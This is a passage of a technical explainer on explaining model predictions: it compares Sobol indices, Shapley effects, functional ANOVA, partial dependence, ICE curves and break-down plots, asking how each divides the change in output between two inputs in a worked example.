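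The variances behind the indices are in square metres. Their square roots are in metres, but the square roots of the parts do not add up to the square root of the total. In the running example, the square roots of 4, 1 and 9 sum to 6, while the square root of their total, 14, is about 3.7.

Sobol indices are averages over the population, so they do not depend on the two inputs being compared. Sobol′ states that the global approach does not specify an input, and calls the indices "a tool for studying the mathematical model" rather than one particular solution. The indices are therefore the same for a change and its reverse, but they depend on the population. If the standard deviation of x₁ doubles, the total variance of x₁ rises from 13 to 52, although the change from a to b is still −9.

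Averaging can also hide a feature that matters greatly for a few inputs. Suppose the output is x₁, plus 10 whenever x₂ exceeds 4, with both features again independent and standard normal. Only about 3 inputs in 100,000 have x₂ above 4, so the total index of x₂ is about 0.003. Yet between the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 5), the output rises by 11, and x₂ contributes 10 of it. This division is undisputed because the model is additive. A feature with a small total index is therefore safe to ignore on average, but it can still account for most of the change between two particular inputs.

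### Why permutation importance is twice the total variance

Shuffling a feature is the same operation as redrawing it in step 4. Permutation importance is computed from the model's error, while the total index is computed only from its output. Under squared error, however, the noise in the outcome cancels, and the importance equals the average squared change in the output. Step 4 halves this average, so the permutation importances of 26 and 20 are 2 × 13 and 2 × 10.

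This result requires squared error, independent features and a model whose prediction at every input equals the average outcome there. Borgonovo and colleagues prove it for a perfect predictor, and it still holds when pure noise is added to the outcome. It can fail when the model fits badly. If the outcome were unrelated to the features, shuffling x₁ would leave the average error unchanged, so its permutation importance would be zero. The total variance of x₁ would still be 13, because a Sobol index describes the model and doesn't depend on the outcome.

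The factor of 2 also depends on the software. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) shows that, with independent features and enough data, scikit-learn's version of permutation importance and Breiman's tree-by-tree version both approach twice the total variance. A version in randomForestSRC approaches the total variance itself, which would be 13 for x₁. It shuffles the feature separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error, so the randomness of the redraw averages out. Bénard and colleagues credit Gregorutti with first connecting permutation importance to Sobol indices, in 2015.

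When features are correlated, the factor of 2 survives for conditional permutation, as Borgonovo and colleagues also prove. With a correlation of 0.9 in the running example, the total variances are 2.47 and 1.9, half of the conditional importances of 4.9 and 3.8. Free shuffling gives x₁ an importance of 40.6, which the formula of Bénard and colleagues splits into three parts:

- 2.5 is the total variance of x₁.
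- 13 is the total variance that x₁ would have if it were independent of x₂.
- 25.1 reflects how far the shuffle shifts the model's average output at given values of x₂.

Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for the last part, which is zero when the features are independent. Here it makes up most of the importance.

### Shapley effects

First-order indices leave out the interactions, and total indices count them more than once. In 2014 Owen proposed a measure that does neither, based on the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its members by giving each member the average amount they add, taken over all the orders in which the team could assemble. In one of his examples, three people could each earn 4 million Swiss francs alone. Pairs could earn 9, 10 or 11 million, and all three together could earn 15 million. Their Shapley values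 are 4.5, 5 and 5.5 million.

For a model, the members are the features, and a group's earnings are the variance that one can explain by knowing those features. In the running example, x₁ explains 4 on its own, and adding x₂ explains the other 10. In the opposite order, x₂ explains 1 and x₁ adds 13. The averages are

x₁: (4 + 13) / 2 = 8.5

x₂: (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5

and they sum to 14. With independent features, the method amounts to splitting each interaction's variance equally among the features involved, so each feature here gets half of the 9. A feature's result always lies between its first-order variance and its total variance. Song, Nelson and Staum, in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, study the measure further, including for dependent features, and their name for it, Shapley effects, has stuck.

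Shapley effects give one number per feature with an exact sum, as the user wants, but the total they divide is the variance. The Shapley value can also divide the change from a to b. Averaging over the same two orders with the model's outputs at the four corners gives +2 for x₁ and −11 for x₂, which sum to the change of −9. x₁ therefore has the larger Shapley effect even though x₂ accounts for more than the whole change.

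### When the features are correlated

The cross terms no longer vanish when the inputs are dependent. An example is the additive model 2x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.5, for which the conditional decomposition gave a spurious interaction earlier. Its terms are 2.5x₁, 2x₂ and −0.5x₁ − x₂, which still sum to the output at every input. Their variances are 6.25, 4 and 1.75, which sum to 12, but the variance of the output is 7. The cross terms account for the difference of −5. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, use the general form of this example to show that the usual definition fails.

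Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 developed a generalised decomposition with a weaker requirement, called hierarchical orthogonality. It requires the term for a group of features to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group within it. An interaction between x₁ and x₂ must therefore be uncorrelated with anything that depends on x₁ alone or on x₂ alone, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other. For 2x₁ + x₂, this sensibly gives main effects of 2x₁ and x₂ and no interaction.

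For the running example with a correlation of 0.5, one can find the terms by hand:

f₁ = 2x₁ + 1.2(x₁² − 1)

f₂ = x₂ + 1.2(x₂² − 1)

f₁₂ = 3x₁x₂ − 1.2(x₁² + x₂²) + 0.9

with a constant of 1.5. The squares appear because x₁ now partly predicts x₂, and so partly predicts the product x₁x₂. The table compares these terms with the ones for independent features. The covariance column holds twice the covariance of f₁ and f₂.

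| | f₁ | f₂ | f₁₂ | Covariance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, correlation 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| Variance, correlation 0.5 | 6.88 | 3.88 | 4.05 | 3.44 | 18.25 |
| Change from a to b, correlation 0 | +2 | −2 | −9 | | −9 |
| Change from a to b, correlation 0.5 | +5.6 | −2 | −12.6 | | −9 |

The correlation cuts the interaction's share of the variance from 64 percent to 22 percent, but the interaction's part in the change grows in size, from −9 to −12.6. Someone who used variance shares as a guide to the change would have concluded that the interaction's part shrank.

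The covariance of 3.44 belongs to both features, so dividing the variance between them requires a rule for allocating it. The usual generalised index adds each term's variance to its covariance with the other terms, and the result can be negative. If the correlation in 2x₁ + x₂ is −0.8, the output's variance is 1.8, of which x₁ gets 2.4 and x₂ gets −0.6. Owen and Prieur object that a feature the model ignores would get zero and so rank above x₂. The minus sign also doesn't explain the change between two inputs, because raising x₂ raises the output. The index is negative only because x₂ tends to cancel some of the variation that x₁ causes.

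Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley effects for dependent features because they are never negative and always sum to the variance. In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley effects are 10.25 and 8. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists as a limitation that a feature with no effect on the output can still get a share of the variance. If the model is f = x₁ and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, then x₂ gets 40.5 percent of the variance. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the output. But the share can't be read as a contribution to a change, since switching x₂ doesn't change this model's output.

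### Making the generalised decomposition computable

The generalised decomposition does not exist for every population. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proves that it exists and is unique under a condition on the joint density. For any group of features, the density must everywhere be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if that group were independent of the rest. The condition fails when dependence between features rules out some combinations of values, as in a population where x₁ never exceeds x₂. Correlated normal features also violate it, so the theorem does not cover the example above, even though the decomposition exists there.

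Even when the decomposition exists, its terms still have to be computed. Each term has a formula when the features are independent, but with dependent features analysts had to solve a large optimisation problem or use methods for particular kinds of model. One such method is TreeHFD, which *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) says estimates the decomposition from tree ensembles and a sample of data.

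*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit building blocks for continuous features. Each block for a group of features is a product of polynomials, one per feature, divided by the group's joint density. Averaging over the population means multiplying by the density and integrating, so the density cancels. This leaves an integral of polynomials that each integrate to zero, which gives hierarchical orthogonality however the features depend on each other.

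Ferrere and colleagues prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in these blocks, and that the blocks for a group produce exactly the term for that group. The expansion is also stable, so a small change in the function changes the coefficients only slightly. If the features are independent, the result is the classical decomposition. The proof assumes that the features lie in a bounded box and that their density is bounded above and away from zero throughout it. The decomposition can then be computed by estimating the coefficients from data. They offer a simple estimator as a proof of concept and leave studying its accuracy for later work. In their experiments, main effects and pair terms often captured most of the output's variance.

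*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact decomposition for categorical features under any form of dependence. The decomposition is unique if every combination of categories has a positive probability. If some combinations never occur, a decomposition still exists but there may be many, and most real tables have empty combinations. In an earlier paper on yes-or-no features, *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that no standard rule picks out the best one, and they use a penalised regression that favours simple solutions. Computing every term exactly is practical only up to about 10,000 combinations, and 14 yes-or-no features already produce more than that.

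These results give the terms before squaring, with their signs and units. Both 2026 papers also turn the terms into one number per feature at each input by splitting every interaction equally among its features. Subtracting the numbers at a from those at b gives −2.5 for x₁ and −6.5 for x₂ when the features are independent, and −0.7 and −8.3 when their correlation is 0.5. Both pairs sum to the full change of −9, so the terms that produce Sobol indices can also divide the change exactly, but the division depends on the population.

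## Why do partial dependence readings not add up to the change?

Partial dependence curves keep the signs and units that Sobol indices lose by squaring, but the changes in each feature's curve from its baseline value to its target value need not add up to the change in the output. In the running example, they add up to 0, while the output falls by 9.

### What a point on the curve means

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence alongside gradient boosting, a way of building a predictive model from many small decision trees. The partial dependence of the output on feature i at the value v is

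PDᵢ(v) = E[f(v, X₋ᵢ)],

where E averages over the other features, X₋ᵢ, as they occur in the population. To estimate the curve from data:

1. Choose a value v.
2. Write v into the feature's column in every record, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on all the altered records and average the outputs.
4. Repeat for other values of v and join the points.

Computing partial dependence at 25 values with 1,000 records takes 25,000 model runs. For tree models, Friedman gives a shortcut that needs only the trees. It follows both branches wherever a tree splits on another feature, and weights each branch by the share of training records that took it.

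*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes a point on the curve as the model's average prediction if every patient had the same value of the feature. For a lender, the point at $10,000 of debt is the average predicted risk if every applicant owed $10,000 but kept their own income and payment history. This differs from the average predicted risk of the applicants who do owe $10,000, since they may also have lower incomes. Friedman chose the first average because the second includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the debt. However, giving every applicant the same debt creates some records with combinations of values that never occur, as shuffling also does.

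### Reading the curves at a and b

In the running example, fixing x₁ at v gives the output 2v + x₂ + 3vx₂. Since x₂ averages 0, the curve for x₁ is 2v. Fixing x₂ at w gives 2x₁ + w + 3x₁w, which averages to w, the curve for x₂.

| | At a = (1, 1) | At b = (2, −1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve for x₁ | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Curve for x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum of readings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Model output | 6 | −3 | −9 |

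Software often shifts each curve so that it averages zero, but this makes no difference here, because the shift cancels in the subtraction.

Each difference is an average over records that may be very different from a or b. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 changes the output by 2 + 3x₂, which is +5 when x₂ is 1, −1 when x₂ is −1, and +2 on average. Lowering x₂ from 1 to −1 changes the output by −2 − 6x₁, which is −8 when x₁ is 1 and −14 when x₁ is 2. The average change is only −2 because the population is centred on x₁ = 0, and both of our inputs have a higher x₁.

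The readings can fail to add up even when only one feature changes, so there is no dispute over which feature gets the interaction. If the target were (2, 1), only x₁ would differ from the baseline, so completeness and missingness would assign it the whole change of +5, but the curve gives it +2. Between (1, −1) and (2, −1), again only x₁ differs and the output falls by 1, but the curve still gives +2, which has the wrong sign.

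### Exactly what is missing

Let f₀ be the average output, let fᵢ(xᵢ) = PDᵢ(xᵢ) − f₀, and call everything else I:

I(x) = f(x) − f₀ − f₁(x₁) − … − fₙ(xₙ).

This remainder is the sum of all the interaction terms in the functional ANOVA decomposition. Writing the equation out at b and at a and subtracting gives

f(b) − f(a) = [PD₁(b₁) − PD₁(a₁)] + … + [PDₙ(bₙ) − PDₙ(aₙ)] + I(b) − I(a).

The change therefore equals the summed readings plus I(b) − I(a), the difference between the interaction terms at the two inputs. In the running example, I is 3x₁x₂, which goes from 3 to −6, so the difference is −9. The proof does not assume that the features are independent. If they are correlated, I contains the interaction terms of the marginal decomposition.

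The sum is right for every pair of inputs if and only if the model is additive. If the sum is always right, then I is constant, so the model is a constant plus one function per feature, which makes it additive. Conversely, if the model is additive, each partial dependence curve equals that feature's own function plus a constant, so each reading gives the feature the change in its own function.

Friedman's two data sets illustrate both cases. In the first, he predicts the income of 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area from 13 other answers on a questionnaire. Allowing interactions barely improves the predictions, so he uses a model without any and notes that the curves describe each feature's contribution completely. One could therefore read the difference in predicted income between any two customers from the plots. The second data set has 13,317 garnets, and the model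 predicts their titanium content from other chemicals and the geological setting. Allowing interactions cuts the average error from 57 to 43 percent of the error from always guessing the best constant. Predicted titanium hardly depends on gallium when a garnet contains little zirconium, but depends on it more as zirconium rises. The single-feature curves will therefore generally miss part of the difference in predicted titanium between two garnets that differ in both gallium and zirconium.

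The readings can also add up to the change by accident. If the target were (2, 0.5), the product x₁x₂ would be 1 at both inputs, so the interaction would add nothing to the total change. The readings would be +2 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂, which add up to the actual rise of 1.5. But switching x₁ raises the output by 5 if it comes first and by 3.5 if it comes second, so +2 is too low in either order.

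Friedman also counts the curve as a complete description when the model is a product of one function of the feature and another function of the rest. The running example has this form apart from a constant, since it equals (3x₁ + 1)(x₂ + ⅔) − ⅔. In such cases the curve has the right shape. Here, the output is a straight line in x₁ for any fixed x₂, and so is the curve. But the curve's slope is 2, while the model's slope is 2 + 3x₂, which is negative whenever x₂ is below −⅔.

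### The best additive summary, and what it loses

It would be wrong to conclude that partial dependence is a poor way to summarise a model one feature at a time. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that it is the best way, under one condition. If the features are independent and the output has finite variance, then among all functions of the form

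constant + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ),

the one with the smallest mean squared distance from the model is f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), the average output plus the centred partial dependence curves.

Like the Sobol indices, the proof relies on the fact that the remainder I is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature when the features are independent. No choice of g₁ to gₙ can therefore remove any of it. Multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient does not help either, because the best coefficient is already 1.

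The share of the output's variance that the summed curves reproduce is thus a property of the model and the population. In the running example, the curves reproduce 5/14 of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the other 9/14, about 64 percent. Selbæk and Hammer point out that explaining a complicated model with one curve per feature loses exactly as much as approximating it with an additive model.

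Their theorem concerns outputs, but a result for changes follows quickly. Draw two inputs A and B independently from the population. The change f(B) − f(A) is a difference between two independent quantities with variance 14, so its variance is 28. The part that the curves miss, I(B) − I(A), has variance 2 × 9 = 18. The share lost is 18/28 = 9/14, the same as for the outputs. The same cancellation of the factor 2 occurs in any model with independent features, so **the share of variance in the change that the readings lose equals the non-additive share of the model's variance.**

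For a random pair in the running example, the typical (root mean square) miss is about 4.2, and the typical change is 5.3. The pair a and b, with a miss of 9, is worse than most. Real questions seldom concern random pairs. For example, a declined applicant may be compared with the most similar accepted one. If two inputs share the same value of x₁ but are otherwise random, the change has a mean square of 20, of which the curve for x₂ misses 18, or 90 percent. If they share x₂ instead, the curve for x₁ misses 18 out of 26, or 69 percent. Both figures are higher than the 64 percent for random pairs, even though a change in a single feature is the easiest kind to attribute.

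With independent features, a method can beat the partial dependence readings on average only if it lets a feature's number depend on the values of the other features at a and b. Suppose instead that each feature's number can be any function of only that feature's two values, aᵢ and bᵢ. If we treat each pair (Aᵢ, Bᵢ) as one composite feature, the composites are independent of one another, so the projection theorem applies to f(B) − f(A) as a function of them. The best sum of single-composite functions is again the sum of the partial dependence differences.

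The theorem fails when features are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, the partial dependence curves are still 2x₁ and x₂, because partial dependence uses the overall distribution of the other feature. Their sum now leaves 62 percent of the output's variance unexplained. The best additive summary is the sum of the main effects from the generalised decomposition, which include squared terms, and it leaves only 22 percent unexplained. But it is best only on average, and for the change from a to b it gives 5.6 − 2 = +3.6, which is further from the actual change of −9 than the 0 from partial dependence.

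### Adding surfaces for pairs and larger groups

Partial dependence can also be computed for two features at once. One writes chosen values into both columns, averages the outputs, and plots the result as a surface, as Friedman does for pairs of chemicals in the garnets. Subtracting the average output and the two single-feature terms leaves the pair's interaction term, which accounts for the missing −9 in the running example.

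The same subtraction works for any number of features, and *PDD-SHAP* (2022) calls the result the Partial Dependence Decomposition. The partial dependence on all n features together is f itself, because no features remain to average over. With every subset included, the terms therefore sum to f(x) at every input, and their differences sum to f(b) − f(a). But this is the functional ANOVA decomposition again, with its 2ⁿ − 1 terms, and the −9 still belongs to two features jointly.

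*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) recommends estimating the whole decomposition instead of relying on plots or SHAP values. It proposes an algorithm that computes all the partial dependence functions of a tree model with much less computation, but the decomposition still has more terms than there are features.

Selbæk and Hammer note that their theorem extends to pair terms, so with independent features the curves and pair terms together give the best summary without higher interactions. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. One of their data sets, on spam e-mail, has 57 features, which make 1,596 pairs. Most pair terms are close to zero, but choosing which to keep requires some fitting, and the summary still leaves out any interaction among three or more features.

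Friedman also suggests using the larger functions to put features that interact strongly into one group. If a group doesn't interact with the features outside it, its partial dependence gives its additive contribution (*Function Trees* (2024) states the condition). If the running example had a third feature, entering through a term 4x₃, the group of x₁ and x₂ would account for −9 and x₃ would account for 4 times its own change, with nothing left over. Such grouping divides the change exactly among the groups, and a lender might be content to report how much debt and income together raised the risk. The division is less useful when interactions link most of the features, because those features all end up in the same group.

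### Opposite effects and regional curves

The curve for x₁ in the running example is too shallow at a and slopes the wrong way at b. Averaging can also flatten a curve altogether. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) simulate an outcome that equals x₃ plus 3x₁ when x₃ is positive, and x₃ minus 3x₁ otherwise, with a little noise. The features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A small neural network trained on 500 observations predicts new cases well, but its partial dependence curve for x₁ is nearly horizontal. Moving x₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 actually raises the outcome by about 3 in half the cases and lowers it by about 3 in the other half.

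Their remedy, GADGET, splits the population into regions and draws separate curves in each. A partial dependence curve is the average of the individual conditional expectation curves, one for each record, and GADGET uses how far these stray from the average as a measure of interaction:

1. Shift each record's curve so that it averages zero. This removes effects that have nothing to do with the feature.
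2. At each value of the feature, add up the squared distances between the records' curves and their average.
3. Try splitting the records at various thresholds of various features, and keep the split that most reduces the total.
4. Repeat within each part until further splits gain little or the regions become too many.

In the simulation, GADGET splits once, at x₃ = −0.003, which removes almost 99 percent of the spread in the curves for x₁. The curve rises in one region and falls in the other. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if the allowed splitting features include all those involved in the interactions, enough splitting removes the spread. The model is then additive within each final region, and the regional curves sum to it. For two inputs in the same region, the differences between their readings on these curves therefore add up to the change in the model's output.

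On real data, a few splits can remove most of the disagreement between individual and average curves. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, apply a more general version to models of hourly bicycle rentals. Splitting by working day separates the commuting peaks from the afternoon peak on days off. For gradient-boosted trees, one level of splits leaves 30 percent of the disagreement, two levels leave 12 percent, and three leave 4 percent. They caution that smoothly varying effects may need many regions. This applies to the product in the running example, where splitting at x₂ = 0 leaves 36 percent of the spread in the curves for x₁, and splitting each half again still leaves about 12 percent.

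The harder problem is that a and b may lie in different regions. In the simulated function, if x₁ is 0.5 at both inputs and x₃ rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the output rises from −2 to 2. x₃ must get the whole +4 because x₁ doesn't change. But the centred regional curve for x₁ is −1.5 at the first input and +1.5 at the second, a difference of +3. The centred curve for x₃ is 0 at both, and the remaining +1 is the difference between the regions' average outputs. These differences add up to exactly +4, but they assign +3 of it to x₁ and none to x₃.

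*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds regional curves into the predictive model, and its plots mark where such border crossings occur. In its bicycle model, moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers predicted rentals by 353 on any working day and raises them by 134 on any day off. Moving from before to after 6:30 am also switches which curves apply to temperature and year, so the prediction rises by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve indicates, depending on the other features. Even so, people may find regional curves easier to use than pair surfaces. When 25 participants answered questions about how changing the hour affects the prediction, they got 54 percent right with the regional curves and 34 percent with a main curve and heatmaps, although the study didn't balance the order in which they saw the two.

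In the running example, splitting at x₂ = 0 puts a and b on opposite sides. The slope of the curve for x₁ becomes about 4.4 on a's side and −0.4 on b's side. Reading each input from its own region gives a total change of −7.2, much closer to the actual −9 than the 0 obtained without the split. Of this, −5.2 goes to x₁, −0.4 to x₂ and −1.6 to the difference between the regions' averages. But switching x₁ from its baseline to its target value changes the output by +5 if x₁ is switched before x₂, and by −1 if after. The split recovers most of the total by attributing to x₁ an effect of moving x₂.

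## How far do individual conditional expectation curves get?

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve follows one record as a single feature varies, whereas a partial dependence curve averages over many records. If only one feature differs between the two inputs, that feature's ICE curve gives the exact change in the output. If both features differ, as in the running example, the changes along the curves at a add up to −3 and those along the curves at b add up to −15, but the output changes by −9.

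### One curve per record

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced ICE curves to show the variation that partial dependence averages away. For a record x and a feature i, the height of the curve at the value v is

ICEᵢ(v; x) = f(v, x₋ᵢ),

where x₋ᵢ is the rest of that record. Averaging these heights over all records gives the partial dependence at v. In the running example, the curve for x₁ is a straight line whose slope, 2 + 3x₂, depends on the record's second feature. The average slope is 2, the slope of the partial dependence curve.

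ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. A centred ICE curve subtracts the model's output for that record at a chosen value of the feature, so all the curves are zero there. Goldstein and colleagues suggest using the feature's lowest or highest value in the data. To compare a with b, one would choose aᵢ instead, and the curve's height at bᵢ is then the effect of switching feature i from aᵢ to bᵢ in that record.

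A derivative ICE curve plots the slope of an ICE curve. If a feature doesn't interact with the others, its ICE curves are parallel and its derivative curves coincide. In the running example, the derivative curves for x₁ are flat, at 5 for record a and −1 for record b.

One of Goldstein and colleagues' data sets comes from a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model predicts each patient's depression score after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other features. The partial dependence on treatment is flat, as if the choice made no difference. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changes the predicted score by −3 to +3 points, almost 20 percent of the range of scores in the trial. The model generally predicts better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried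 ones.

The two points on each patient's curve here are predictions for complete inputs that differ only in treatment, so the whole difference between them is attributable to treatment. In the running example, ICE curves also give the correct values, +5 and −1, for the two changes in x₁ alone that partial dependence got wrong.

### Two readings for each feature

When several features differ, each has an ICE curve through a and another through b. Call the effect of switching feature i from aᵢ to bᵢ its step:

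step at a = f(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − f(a)

step at b = f(b) − f(aᵢ, b₋ᵢ)

The step at a switches the feature while all the others are at their baseline values. The step at b switches it last, so its size is how much the output at b would drop if only that feature were switched back.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at a | +5 | −8 | −3 |
| Step at b | −1 | −14 | −15 |
| Actual change | | | −9 |

Each number is correct for the switch it describes, but someone using only the curves through a would report that x₁ pushed the output up, while someone using only those through b would report that it pushed the output down.

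In sensitivity analysis, Borgonovo calls the step at a the first-order finite-change sensitivity index. It is the feature's main effect in the anchored decomposition. The step at b is the total index, which is the main effect plus every interaction that involves the feature. The difference f(b) − f(a) is the sum of all the anchored terms. Returning feature i to its baseline value removes every term that contains i and leaves the others unchanged, so the step at b is the sum of the removed terms.

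This lets us compute the total index with far fewer model runs than its definition suggests. With 20 features, computing every anchored term takes 1,048,576 model runs, while computing the steps at both ends takes 42. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) uses this shortcut on a model of how often a nuclear reactor's core would be damaged after a large loss of coolant. Interactions dominate the change in that model, and including them considerably changes the ranking of the inputs.

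It also explains why the two sums are wrong. The steps at a leave out the interaction of −6, and the steps at b count it twice. In general, the first sum leaves out an interaction among k features, and the second counts it k times. Fumagalli and colleagues call a feature's step at a its pure effect and its step at b its full effect.

Averaging each feature's two steps gives +2 for x₁ and −11 for x₂, which do sum to −9. But this works only when no interaction involves more than two features. If the output is the product of three features that all go from 0 to 1, every step at a is 0 and every step at b is 1. Each average is then 0.5, so the three sum to 1.5, although the output rises by only 1.

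### What the two steps reveal about interactions

For any two inputs a and b, if a feature's step at a differs from its step at b, the feature interacts with at least one other, because without interactions switching it would have the same effect at both inputs. The difference between the steps is the sum of all the anchored interactions involving the feature. In the running example, this sum is −6 for both features.

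With two features, equal steps mean the interaction term for this change is zero, so the steps at *a* add up to the change and the order of switching doesn't matter. The features may still interact between other pairs of inputs. With three or more features, equal steps are weaker evidence, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 if an applicant has at least two of three warning flags, and 0 otherwise. The baseline applicant has no flags and the target applicant has all three. Adding any one flag to the baseline leaves the output at 0, and removing any one from the target leaves it at 1, so all six steps are zero even though the output rises from 0 to 1 between the two applicants. Each pair of flags has an interaction of +1 and the three together have one of −2, so the interactions involving any one flag sum to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

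*A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* warns about such cancellation and states that the method is sure to detect interactions if the model is monotonic. The flag example shows that ordinary monotonicity is not enough, since adding a flag never lowers the output and the terms still cancel. A stronger condition, which Borgonovo and colleagues call Δ-monotonicity, is enough. It requires every anchored term to be zero or positive whenever no feature decreases, so no negative term can cancel a positive one. This condition is hard to confirm for a complicated model without computing the terms.

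A safeguard that takes less computation is to check whether the steps at a add up to the change. In the flag example they sum to 0 instead of 1, which reveals the interactions. With three features, passing both checks rules out interactions in the change from a to b. If each feature's step is the same at a and at b, the three pair terms must be equal and the triple term must be −2 times their common value. If the steps also add up to the change, that value must be zero.

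With four features, even both checks together can fail. An example is f = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), with every feature going from 0 to 1. All eight steps are zero, and so is the total change. But when the features are switched in numerical order, the output rises by 1 at x₂ and falls by 1 at x₃.

If the steps differ, the fitted model has an interaction, but that interaction need not reflect a pattern in the data. Even if a and b are real applicants, a record that combines one's income with the other's debts and payment history may not resemble any real applicant. Goldstein and colleagues recommend marking the observed value on each ICE curve, since the rest of the curve is extrapolation. In one of their simulations, x₁ and x₂ are never both positive. A random forest trained on the data still gives curves that rise with x₁ when both are positive, because it extends the pattern it learned from the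 other regions. In their wine data, a neural network's predicted quality for some low-alcohol wines rises with pH over a range where the data contain no such wines.

### Chaining the steps

The steps at a miss the interaction because they all start from the same record. One can instead switch one feature to its value in b, keep that value, and read the next feature's step from the ICE curve of the resulting record. After n steps, the record is b. The steps sum to f(b) − f(a) for any model, because each one starts at the output where the last one ended.

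In the running example, the two possible chains are the lists from the first section, (+5, −14) and (−1, −8). Neither the model nor the requirements for an additive decomposition provide a reason to choose one over the other.

Ten features can be switched in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and n features in n! orders. The number a feature receives depends only on which features switched before it, so with ten features it can take at most 2⁹ = 512 values. The first feature to switch gets its step at a, and the last gets its step at b.

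The values in between can lie outside the range of those two steps. In the flag example, a flag gets 0 if it switches first or last and 1 if it switches second, so each flag receives the whole change in two of the six orders and nothing in the other four. If an analyst reports only one chain, the result depends on the order as much as on the model, unless there is a reason for the order, such as the dates on which the features changed.

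### Break-down plots

A break-down plot shows a chain like this as a series of bars, each starting where the last one ended. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, start from the model's average prediction instead of a baseline input. They set the features one at a time to their values in the record they want to explain, averaging over the features not yet set, until they reach that record's prediction.

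The bars for b in the running example therefore sum to −3, the output at b minus the average output of 0, and not to the change of −9 from a. Fixing x₁ first moves the average to 4, and then fixing x₂ lowers it to −3, so the bars are +4 for x₁ and −7 for x₂. In the other order, the bars are −2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

Staniak and Biecek avoid trying every order by choosing one with a greedy search, which has two versions. The first starts from the average and fixes the most influential feature first. The second starts from the prediction and first releases the feature that matters least. For b, the first version gives +4 for x₁ and −7 for x₂, while the second gives −2 and −1, so even the sign for x₁ depends on the version used.

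The effect of the order is also visible in simple survival rates from the *Titanic*. Of the male passengers, 20.5 percent survived, but among boys in second class the figure was 91.7 percent. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a textbook chapter, divides the difference in both orders:

| | Second class | Being a boy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class first | −7.0 | +78.2 | +71.2 |
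| Age first | +51.0 | +20.2 | +71.2 |

Men and boys in second class survived less often than male passengers overall, so class lowers the survival rate if it is added before age. If it is added after age, it raises the rate, because boys in second class survived far more often than other boys. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) reports the same reversal in a random forest's prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class, whose ticket class contributes −6.6 percentage points in one order and +48 in another.

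Gosiewska and Biecek propose two remedies. The first is to draw many random orders and add error bars showing how much each contribution varies. In the running example, the error bar for x₁ in the change from a to b would run from −1 to +5, so the reader would at least see that the sign depends on the order.

The second is to give strongly interacting features a joint bar. The textbook chapter does this for an eight-year-old boy in first class whose ticket cost 72 pounds. His class alone raises the average predicted chance of survival by 18.5 points and his fare alone raises it by 14.3, but together they raise it by only 9.8. A fare of 72 pounds is high for the ship but below the median for first class. The joint bar avoids an arbitrary split between fare and class, but it gives the user no separate number for each. It still depends on the order, shrinking from 9.8 to 3.9 points when the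 boy's age comes first.

To explain the change from a to b, a break-down can start from f(a) instead of the average prediction and take the unfixed features from a. This gives the chains of the previous section. Subtracting a break-down of a from a break-down of b gives differences that sum to f(b) − f(a), but it is less satisfactory because a feature that didn't change can get a share. Between (1, 1) and (2, 1), with x₁ fixed first in both break-downs, x₁ gets +2 and the unchanged x₂ gets +3.

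### An importance measure built from ICE curves

In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) use ICE curves to rank features. They compute the standard deviation of each curve as the feature varies over its distribution, then report the average and spread of these standard deviations across records. The average measures importance, and a large spread indicates interactions.

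In the running example, the curve for x₁ has a standard deviation of |2 + 3x₂|, which is 5 for record a and 1 for record b. The table compares the results for the whole population with an older measure, the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve.

| | Partial dependence | ICE average | ICE spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2.91 | 2.13 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2.53 | 1.90 |

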